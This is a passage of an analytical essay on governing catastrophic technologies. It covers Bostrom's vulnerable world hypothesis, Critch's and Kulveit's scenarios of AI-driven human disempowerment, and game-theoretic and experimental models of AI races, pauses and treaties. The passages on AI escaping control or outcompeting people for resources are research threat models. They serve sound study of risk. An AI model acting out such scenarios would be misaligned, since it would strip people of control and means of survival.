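*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives a reason to be more hopeful about defence. Nielsen calls simple, cheap instructions for causing a catastrophe "recipes for ruin", and points out that whether they work depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, and fire is less dangerous in a town with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Defensive technology can therefore make some otherwise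 catastrophic inventions less dangerous, provided that somebody has already built and installed it.

### Why policing alone is not enough

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require both extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones that he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He accepts that building such a system risks totalitarianism, even if its builders don't intend to use it fully.

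This policing would not solve a Type-2b problem. Even if every state could perfectly enforce any environmental rule it chose, enough of them would still have to choose the same rule, and each would gain by leaving the burden to the others. Bostrom therefore wants an institution able to compel every state to do its part. He acknowledges that compulsion is not always necessary, since states dealt successfully with the ozone layer by treaty, but he claims that the world has no *reliable* way of solving such problems.

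For Type-2a dangers, stronger policing at home could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Some Type-1 dangers would require both policing and global governance, since a state might refuse to watch its own citizens closely enough, perhaps out of respect for their privacy.

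### Dangers with no attacker

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a further kind of danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. In one, companies hand management over to AI systems, and the most automated companies increasingly trade with one another. This "production web" grows until it depletes things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

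Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning it doesn't depend much on who carries out which part. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him with the idea, explained that roles and market structure account for the outcome better than the conduct of particular firms does. If one company drops out for ethical reasons, a competitor can take over its customers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any sudden jump in AI capability or any plot by AI systems. Their premise is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumers' spending equals about 70 percent of output. Workers earn money, and what they buy largely determines what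 companies make. This arrangement could come apart in the following way:

1. An AI system becomes able to do a job better or more cheaply than a person. Its owner can copy it for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train.
2. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, so their directors hand over more decisions too.
3. Workers and employers expect further automation and invest less in human skills, which makes the next replacement easier.
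4. The share of income that goes to workers falls. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households have less to spend.
5. Human wants guide less of what the economy produces, and more of its output goes to AI operations such as building computing infrastructure.
6. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on people's work, so they have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion in favour of more automation.
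7. In the worst case, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that still looks rich.

Defences against attack would not interrupt any of these steps. The directors in step 2 give up control willingly, so secure computers don't prevent it. Vaccines and missile defences don't protect a worker's job. Buterin's defences against deception might help, since voters who understood what was happening could try to stop it, but they would not stop companies from lobbying openly and truthfully. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and places much of the remedy "downstream", in managing how society takes up AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

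It is less obvious why AI systems that did what their owners wanted would let those owners starve. Feeding everybody would take only a small part of such a productive economy's output. Critch answers that boards of directors would tell their automated chief executives to stop consulting them, because consultation slows a company down. Every board would prefer that all companies kept consulting, but the boards would fail to agree on this. This explains well how owners could lose influence, but it explains starvation less well, because a system that still served its shareholders would presumably secure food for them once food ran short. People who owned no shares, and whose government no longer needed their taxes, would be in more danger.

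Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped before AI could replace most workers, the later steps might never happen.

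### Replies to the argument

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, as many people in technology say, and had not seen a data series that shows it. He quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found nuclear weapons roughly equal to the AK-47 rifle, with no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. This is reasonable evidence against a steady rise, but much weaker evidence against a single black ball, which could come without any earlier trend. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

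Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". People can imagine extreme disasters that only more governance would prevent and others that more governance would cause, and it may be very hard to weigh one against the other. He criticises Bostrom for looking for new benefits of governance while saying little about its possible new dangers.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range and says that nobody can test them in the usual way, since they concern every technology people might ever invent. He used to assume that the world was friendly but now takes seriously the possibility that it isn't. He suggests looking for "provably beneficial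 surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while giving people at least as much liberty as they have now. He thinks surveillance could be designed much better, since most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight. Bostrom's compatible idea is a system that works only if several independent parties give permission. Like Buterin's three signatures for a pause, this would divide control of a central power among several bodies.

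Some defenders of rapid progress use Bostrom's urn to argue against him. They argue that every dangerous invention probably has an antidote, so having more inventors improves the chance that the antidote arrives in time. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, of which one is black and one is its antidote. Drawing them one at a time gives a 50 percent chance that the antidote comes before the black ball. Drawing five at a time gives a 72 percent chance that it comes before the black ball or in the same handful. But an antidote protects people only after factories have produced it and people have installed or taken it. The argument also assumes that an antidote exists for everything, which Bostrom doubts.

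The same critics argue more convincingly that a clumsy ban could hold back useful applications of a technology more than dangerous ones. If an international body banned a cheap way of enriching uranium, companies that wanted it for power stations would probably comply, while a government that wanted bombs might not.

Others doubt that a singleton would end conflict. Abolishing separate states would end wars between them, but the ethnic, religious and political quarrels that cause civil wars would remain. Quarrels between parties in a well-run country usually do less harm than wars between countries, so the change could still be an improvement, depending on whether the central government kept control of its worst weapons. By one account that Bostrom cites, the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Giving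 a government more power also doesn't guarantee that it will solve a problem, because it needs the will to act. Many states subsidise fossil fuels at home, where they already have the power to stop.

### The least authority for each danger

Neither side has stated a minimum for every danger, so some entries in this table extend a writer's general position to a case he did not discuss. The middle column draws mainly on Buterin, Jervis and Critch, and the last column mainly on Bostrom.

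| Danger that remains after defence | Least authority for those who favour dispersed power | Least authority for those who favour central power |
|---|---|---|
| A few people can cheaply kill millions | Existing governments, with widespread filters, monitoring and vaccines | Near-perfect policing in every state, and a power able to compel states that refuse |
| A great power gains by striking first | Treaties between states with secure defences | An authority that can ban the weapons and inspect everywhere |
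| Developers race to launch unsafe AI | Legal liability, and a temporary pause that several international bodies control jointly | An authority that can regulate every developer |
| Many small harms add up | National rules and treaties | An institution that can compel every state |
| A technology has a hidden flaw | Careful research before each step | The same, with power to restrain less careful developers |
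| People gradually lose influence to AI | Agreements among companies and states on what to delegate | Power to hold every state to the same limits, though Kulveit and colleagues know of no workable plan |

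## Formal models of cooperation without an enforcer

How much authority is needed to manage a danger depends partly on whether self-interested powers would keep a promise that nobody could enforce. Game theorists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets a score of *R* if both cooperate and a lower score, *P*, if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets *T*, the highest score, and the other player gets the lowest. In a single round, each player scores more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get *P*, although both would prefer *R*.

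### How soon cheating comes to light

Repetition can change this, because a cheat may lose the other player's future cooperation. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them cheats, and then cheat forever. A *discount factor* *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is low for an impatient player, and also for a government that may not be in office next round. Cooperating forever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth *T* now and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good if

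*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, a player keeps the agreement if they value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

If cheating goes undetected for *k* rounds, the cheater collects *T* each round before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The first case was *k* = 1. With *k* = 4, the same payoffs require a discount factor of about 0.84. Faster detection therefore allows less patient governments to keep an agreement.

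This reasoning fails if one successful cheat ends the game. For a player with *d* = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30, and cheating followed by retaliation is worth 14. But if cheating brings permanent dominance, with a payoff of 5 in every round and nobody left to retaliate, it is worth 50. Cheating is then the better choice if its chance of bringing dominance is above 44 percent. More patience hardly helps, since raising *d* to 0.99 raises that threshold only to 49 percent. Defences help more. If they keep a betrayed state able to respond, as Jervis hoped, one move can no longer end the game, and it becomes a repeated game again.

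*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar logic to two blocs that agree to limit AI. It evaluates an agreement by how much breaking it first would improve a bloc's chance of winning the race. If each bloc could verify the other's compliance almost in real time, a bloc that cheated would have to complete its decisive move very quickly, perhaps within hours.

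### Treaties among many countries

The *folk theorems*, a family of results about repeated games, imply that if players are patient enough and expect to keep meeting, a very wide range of outcomes can last without an enforcer, including full cooperation. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), objected that this assumes the players never renegotiate. Retaliation usually hurts the countries that carry it out, so after a breach they have a reason to forgive and start again, and a country considering cheating can count on that. Barrett explains that two players can still sustain full cooperation when renegotiation is possible, but three or more may not be able to.

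Barrett had studied the problem earlier with two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). One jointly determines the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders. The other is an infinitely repeated game in which the parties can renegotiate. When many countries share the resource, agreements in both models achieve little more than the countries would separately.

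To see why in a simplified example, suppose a hundred countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 1. No country acts alone, because it would pay 2.5 to gain 1. Three countries can make a deal, because each gains 3 and pays 2.5. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting, since 2 is less than 2.5, and the country that left loses its net gain of 0.5. A fourth country would net 1.5 by joining but gets 3 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. Full cooperation would have given every country a net gain of 97.5.

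If each cut gives every country a benefit of 2 instead, full cooperation is worth about twice as much, but the stable treaty shrinks to two members. Barrett calls a similar general result "depressing": cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the most. When the gains are large, deterring free riders takes stiff penalties, and countries may doubt that anyone will impose penalties that also harm the punisher. Negotiators can settle for a treaty that everybody signs but that demands little. *Game theory* (2013), a commentary in *Nature Climate Change*, describes the choice as one between few signatories and shallow commitments. Barrett notes that restricting trade with outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did, can sometimes make joining worthwhile.

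Barrett's warning about large numbers applies less directly to AI because only a few powers lead in it. But with the first set of payoffs, a treaty among five powers would still have only three members, and it would achieve little if either of the other two powers built an uncontrollable machine.

### When one failure is enough

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, classified shared goods by how people's contributions combine. Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9:

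- If the total is what counts, as with cuts in greenhouse gases, they get 16.
- If the good is a weakest-link one, they get 2. A sea wall that each household builds along its own plot is only as good as its lowest stretch.
- If it is a *best-shot* good, they get 9. Once one laboratory has found a vaccine and shared it, further efforts to find the same vaccine add nothing.

These rules give people different reasons to free-ride. A household that lowers its stretch of the wall floods its own house too, so it gains little by skimping. With a best-shot good, everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work. Theory therefore predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot ones, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in the laboratory, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The difficulty with weakest-link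 goods is that nobody wants to build higher than the lowest neighbour. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that when each participant knows only its own costs, several outcomes are stable and even the best of them is inefficient.

An AI safety agreement would involve both of these goods. A reliable method of controlling AI would be a best-shot good if its discoverer published it, so independent powers might each leave too much of the research to others. Restraint is a weakest-link good, but the favourable prediction about free riding applies poorly to it, because a developer that skimps on safety may win the race, a much larger gain than the few bricks a household saves by skimping on its wall.

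When one actor's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, defences can offset some of the danger of having many actors. Suppose ten independent actors each have a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Without defences, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 20 years is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. If defences stop nine in ten failures from becoming catastrophes, that chance rises to 0.999^200, or about 82 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, defences would have to stop more than 97 percent of failures.

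Dropping the independence assumption can raise or lower the chance of survival. If the ten actors used identical methods and would all fail in the same year or not at all, they would count as one actor. Their chance of survival without any defences would then be 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, the same as with defences. Racing lowers the chance of survival, because one actor's haste raises the yearly risk that the others accept. Defences can change behaviour too. If the ten felt safer and took three times the risk, their chance of survival with the same defences would fall from 82 to 55 percent. The calculation also assumes that nobody learns. If every actor halved its yearly risk every five years, the chance of survival without defences would be 39 percent instead of 13.

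### Races to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the risk each developer takes. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability level at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* represents enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

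The paper gives formulas for the *Nash equilibrium*, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. With *µ* = 1 they produce these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
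| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. Strong defences would presumably lower *e*, because losing the race to a rival would be less dangerous. More teams usually increase the danger, but at higher values of *µ* they reduce it if each team knows only its own capability. A higher *µ* always reduces the danger, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by cutting corners. The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so they can't be used to estimate the real chance of disaster.

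In the race model, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, but in repeated-game theory good information is the basis of cooperation. The results differ because the players can do different things with what they learn. Each team in the race model chooses its safety level once and cannot make a deal, so learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to take more risk. In a repeated game, a player who sees a rival cheat can stop cooperating.

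In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two competing firms that can each race, pause or choose any speed in between, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can settle into racing forever or into "pacing". Under pacing, a leader may run some distance ahead of safety but then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Firms tied at the safety limit advance only as fast as safety does.

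Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is stable but permanent joint pacing is not. At intermediate risk both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk only pacing is stable. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

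The firms in this model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race, and safety advances at half the racing speed. The paper's formula then implies that each firm prefers joint racing to joint pacing unless the disaster risk from racing is equivalent to at least 5 percent a year. Two firms could therefore coordinate perfectly and still choose to race, even though everyone else might find a risk far below that unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if the firms accounted for the wider social losses.

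Han and colleagues approached races through *evolutionary game theory*, in which players copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating the best move. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay a cost at each step, while unsafe developers avoid that cost and move *s* times as fast. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but unsafe developers may suffer a setback, with probability *p*. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives thresholds for what follows. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast:

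- When *p* is below 33 percent, taking risks is better for the group, and developers take them.
- When *p* is between 33 and 78 percent, safety would be better for the group, but most developers still ignore it.
- When *p* is above 78 percent, developers learn to be safe without any regulation.

Punishing all unsafe conduct improves outcomes in the middle range but also suppresses useful risk-taking when *p* is low. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a way to avoid this by punishing only developers who promised to be safe and broke the promise. That is encouraging for voluntary agreements, though somebody still has to detect the breach and impose the penalty.

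The 2019 model's prediction that developers will act safely without an enforcer when risk is high depends on its assumption that a setback hurts only the unsafe developer. If a faulty product ruins only the company that made it, competitors learn to be careful. A catastrophe that kills everyone gives careful developers no advantage over reckless ones and leaves nobody to learn from it. The model is therefore more informative about ordinary product accidents than about loss of control.

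### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. In Gan's illustrative figures, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped.

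Each country gains from a joint pause but could also gain by advancing in secret, so they pay for monitoring. Gan finds that they can sustain the pause if enough monitoring to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The difficulty grows over time:

1. Both countries keep adding chips and data centres during the pause. In the example, computing power doubles every six months.
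2. A follower that cheats later therefore reaches the frozen frontier sooner. After 24 months of pause it would need 5.74 months instead of 12.
3. The leader has less time to respond, so deterring the follower takes more monitoring, which costs more.
4. When the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. That happens after 18.9 months.

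Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start. If both sides do matching safety research that each can verify, the original limit becomes 25.5 months. Gan compares these limits with Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years. Even the longest of the three limits is only a little over half that length.

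The pause lengths in Gan's model depend on his assumptions and do not predict how long a real pause would last. He takes the six-month gap from the AI Futures Project's scenario and assumes how much each country values cooperation. He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, leaving out the danger that inspectors might learn military secrets. His finding about the direction of the effect is more useful, because it applies whenever computing power grows during a pause. Limits on new chips and data centres would slow that growth, so a pause that covered hardware as well as training should last longer in his model.

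### Local and global punishment

Punishment costs money and effort, so each member of a group would rather someone else did it. In *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013) asked whether people do better to set up punishing institutions within their own groups or one for the whole population. They had climate policy in mind. In their game, members of small groups decide whether to contribute towards a target, and if too few do, everyone in the group may lose everything.

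They found that local institutions made cooperation more likely, while a global one left the outcome much as it would be without any institution. Santos and Pacheco later took part in a further study that puts numbers on the local effect. In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (2025), Garrido, Santos and colleagues simulate 140 players who meet in groups of eight. Six members of a group must each give up a tenth of what they have, or the whole group risks losing the rest. The researchers recorded how high this risk had to be before groups succeeded about half the time:

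| Institution | Risk of total loss at which about half the groups succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5% |
| Local, punishes those who give nothing | 69.5% |
| Local, rewards contributors | 67.5% |
| Local, its founders vote on whether to punish or reward | 64.0% |

A player who knew that exactly five others would contribute should also contribute at any risk above 10 percent, because that contribution would decide whether the group succeeded. The figures in the table are much higher because it is hard for players who learn only by copying one another to reach five contributors. Local institutions help modestly, and in this version two founders in a group of eight are enough to start one, even if most of the wider population contributes nothing.

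Related models suggest that the advantage of local institutions depends on their design and reach. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, found that local schemes worked best if they only rewarded contributors. Bodnar and Salathé (2012), in *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, modelled local punishers whose reach is shorter than that of the damage, and found that how far they reach strongly affects whether the commons survives. Earlier models fixed the risk in advance, but Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, let it change with the success of cooperation. Their simulated world usually settled at low risk, with most rich countries cooperating most of the time.

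These results support polycentric governance for problems whose damage is local. In the version by Garrido and colleagues, a group that misses its target loses only its own wealth, and the other groups carry on. The results do not support it for an AI that escaped control, because one group's failure could then ruin every group.

### Where optimism and pessimism come from

The most pessimistic analysis is *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that sets out five conditions for a coordination failure that nobody can escape without a radical change in the situation:

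1. Several independent actors each make their own choice.
2. Each can either hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays more whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if none did.
5. Structural barriers prevent enforcement. For example, there is no central authority, or nobody can check what the others are doing.

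The paper proves that universal cheating is the only stable outcome when all five conditions hold, and it argues that AI governance meets them all. The proof is sound for a single round, but much of the wider conclusion comes from the fifth condition, which defines the barriers as severe enough to rule out the repeated-game solutions. The theorem therefore cannot show that enforcement is impossible in any particular case. The third condition is also less secure than the paper suggests. The paper lists bank runs as an example, but a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw. Likewise, a state that believed superintelligence would kill everyone might gladly wait if its rivals waited too.

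The paper also rates the severity of each condition and combines the ratings into a "Tragedy Index". Transformative AI scores 3,981, against 1,000 for both climate change and nuclear rivalry. The abstract calls this a difference of orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about four. The size of the gap also depends on the rating scale, which runs from 10 to 10,000, a choice the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary". On a scale from 1 to 4, the same ratings would average 3.6 for AI and 3.0 for the other two.

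A model's assumptions about what governments want can largely determine whether it predicts cooperation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, safety work slows the growth of capability, so each country cuts it to the minimum. The formula gives no weight to a catastrophe that would destroy both countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

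Other assumptions matter too:

| Question | Assumption that favours cooperation | Assumption that works against it |
|---|---|---|
| What does a successful cheat win? | A temporary gain | Permanent dominance |
| When do others find out? | While they can still respond | After the cheat has a decisive lead |
| Who suffers from recklessness? | The reckless actor, as in Han's model | Everyone, as in Armstrong and colleagues' |
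| How many must hold back? | A few | Many, as in Barrett's treaties |
| How far does a failure spread? | Within one group | To the whole world |

Defensive technology can move some of these answers towards the middle column by making dominance harder to achieve and containing failures. But it does little to reveal secret training runs and may do little to contain a superintelligent AI.

Models cannot show which assumptions describe real governments. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, both firms know how the risk depends on their progress, but real decision-makers disagree about it. If governments prefer restraint only when they believe the yearly risk is at least 5 percent, a government that believes it is 3 percent will prefer to race, even if its rival believes it is 7 percent and both are honest and patient. Where racing and pacing are both stable, the mathematics doesn't predict which one people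 will choose.

The models also provide little evidence about whether a central authority would be better. They are used to study whether independent actors can cooperate, or how an institution should reward and punish them, but they leave out the risk that an enforcer might be captured, turn tyrannical or start a war while establishing itself. A model in which independent powers fail to cooperate therefore doesn't show that people would be safer under a hegemon or a singleton.

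## Controlled experiments with people and with AI agents

Game theorists have to assume what players want, but experimenters can observe real people in the same position, paying them according to how they do and changing one rule at a time. The usual test of cooperation is a *public goods game*. Four players each receive 20 tokens, which they later exchange for money, and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, but if one of them gives nothing instead, that free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24.

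In a public goods experiment, a player who cared only about money would never give anything. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of twelve such experiments. Players gave 40 to 60 percent of their tokens in the early rounds, but 73 percent of players gave nothing in the last round.

### Players who can punish one another

Hobbes thought that promises without a sword behind them were only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with people who shared a resource that they could overuse. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, some could penalise one another but not talk, and some could talk once and then penalise one another. The paper concluded that self-governance is possible. Each group stayed together for a number of rounds that its members didn't know in advance,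 and they could build reputations. Repeated-game theory predicts that cooperation can survive under those conditions, so the experiment left open whether people would punish a cheat when they had nothing to gain.

Fehr and Gächter removed most of the selfish reasons for punishing. Their 112 students played the game described above for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and earned an average of $34 for about two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had given and could assign penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Assigning points also cost the punisher tokens, from 1 for a single point to 30 for ten. Everyone knew which round would be the last. Some groups stayed together, while other players joined a new group every round, so a free rider who reformed after being punished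 would almost certainly benefit someone other than the punisher.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, a player who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of the round's earnings. By the last round, 82.5 percent of the players in these groups gave all their tokens. Barrett doubted that countries would impose penalties that also hurt the punisher. People evidently will, even when they gain nothing materially, and Fehr and Gächter think they do it out of anger. A government or a company's board might be angry too, but it has to justify the cost to voters or shareholders.

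The experimenters also did much of what an authority normally does. Their computer reported every contribution truthfully and collected every penalty. Nobody could hide tokens, leave the group or find out who had punished them. States that wanted to punish a secret AI project would first have to discover it, and the offender would then know who had punished it. The experiment therefore shows that people will enforce a rule when somebody else provides perfect verification, which rival powers would find the hardest part to supply.

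### Where punishment fails

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran almost the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Under the payoffs above, a free rider among three full contributors gains 12 tokens, so the other three could turn that gain into a loss by spending a total of 5 tokens.

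| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment increased contributions in eleven cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five it made no significant difference. Players in every city sometimes punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Revenge is a likely reason. Free riders who lost tokens didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was one of the generous players and punish those players in return. The more a city's students punished people who had given as much as they had or more, the less they contributed, and the correlation was very strong (−0.90).

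Students punished generous players more in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that private punishment works best alongside good public enforcement and is a poor replacement for it. They also see revenge as one reason modern societies leave punishment to the state. This is one of the few experimental results that favour central authority, but it rests on a correlation across sixteen groups of students whose countries differ in many other ways. If the result carries over to world politics, where no court or police force has authority over the parties, a government that penalised a foreign laboratory for recklessness should expect retaliation even if the penalty was justified.

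People may still choose to live under a system of penalties if they can compare it with the alternative. In an experiment published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, players repeatedly chose between a community whose members could penalise one another and one where nobody could. Most avoided the penalties at first, but over time almost everybody moved to the community that had them, and cooperation there became very high. This offers some hope that a few countries could start a strict agreement and attract others. However, the players who stayed outside could harm only themselves, whereas a country outside an AI agreement could also endanger the countries in it.

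### Reaching a target together

In public goods games, every extra token adds the same benefit, but avoiding a catastrophe may require a group to contribute a minimum total. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a climate-themed game for this case in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its rules. Six players started with €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everybody kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the version.

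If the group reached the target, a player who gave a fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20. If nobody gave anything, a player could expect to keep €36 on average when the risk was 10 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €4 when it was 90 percent. The players therefore had a clear financial reason to reach the target only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of the groups reached it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that contributions rose with the risk, but that most groups missed the target by a small margin. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, because at 90 percent risk, six players who stop at €118 keep about €12 between them on average, when another €2 would have let them keep €120.

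These players had equal wealth and knew the target, the risk and what everyone had paid. A failure rate of about half is poor under such favourable conditions, especially if one failure is final. Talking seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later game of this type in which players who could tell one another how they felt and what they expected did better, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication worked by encouraging the willing players to keep paying when the fund was behind, and had no effect on the committed free riders.

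That kind of persistence can rescue a fund when one player gives nothing, because the other five in Milinski's game can still reach €120 by giving €24 each. But restraint is a weakest-link good, so a moratorium fails if one developer goes ahead, however persistent the others are.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In 2012, Barrett and a fellow economist, Astrid Dannenberg, varied another condition, whether players knew the threshold for avoiding catastrophe. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises the findings of such experiments. Groups can coordinate well enough to avoid catastrophe when they know the threshold, but when they don't, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost certain.

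A variation on Milinski's game shows why. The target could be any amount from €60 to €180, all equally likely, and the risk of loss after a failure is 90 percent. Suppose everyone is giving €20 and one player considers holding back a euro. If the target were known to be €120, holding back would raise the chance of losing everything from zero to 90 percent. With the target unknown, it raises the chance by only 0.75 percentage points, so it looks sensible, and every player can reason this way. Players who care only about their own expected earnings would settle at about €12 each, which gives them roughly a one in five chance of keeping the rest. If they could bind one another to give €24 each, the chance would be 73 percent.

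Better knowledge of the target could partly replace that binding promise. If scientists narrowed the target's range to between €110 and €130, the same selfish players could settle on giving about €21 each, with an 85 percent chance of keeping the rest. But they could still get stuck giving nothing, because no player can reach the target alone.

AI developers are like the players who don't know the threshold. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to escape control, or whether there is a sharp threshold. A laboratory considering a slightly larger training run can always tell itself that this step is unlikely to be the fatal one, and it may be right many times before it is wrong. Governments can also disagree in good faith about where the danger starts, while experimenters usually give all players the same range of possible thresholds. An agreement to stop before the threshold is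 therefore harder to sustain than Milinski's game suggests, and tests that narrowed down where the danger starts would make it easier.

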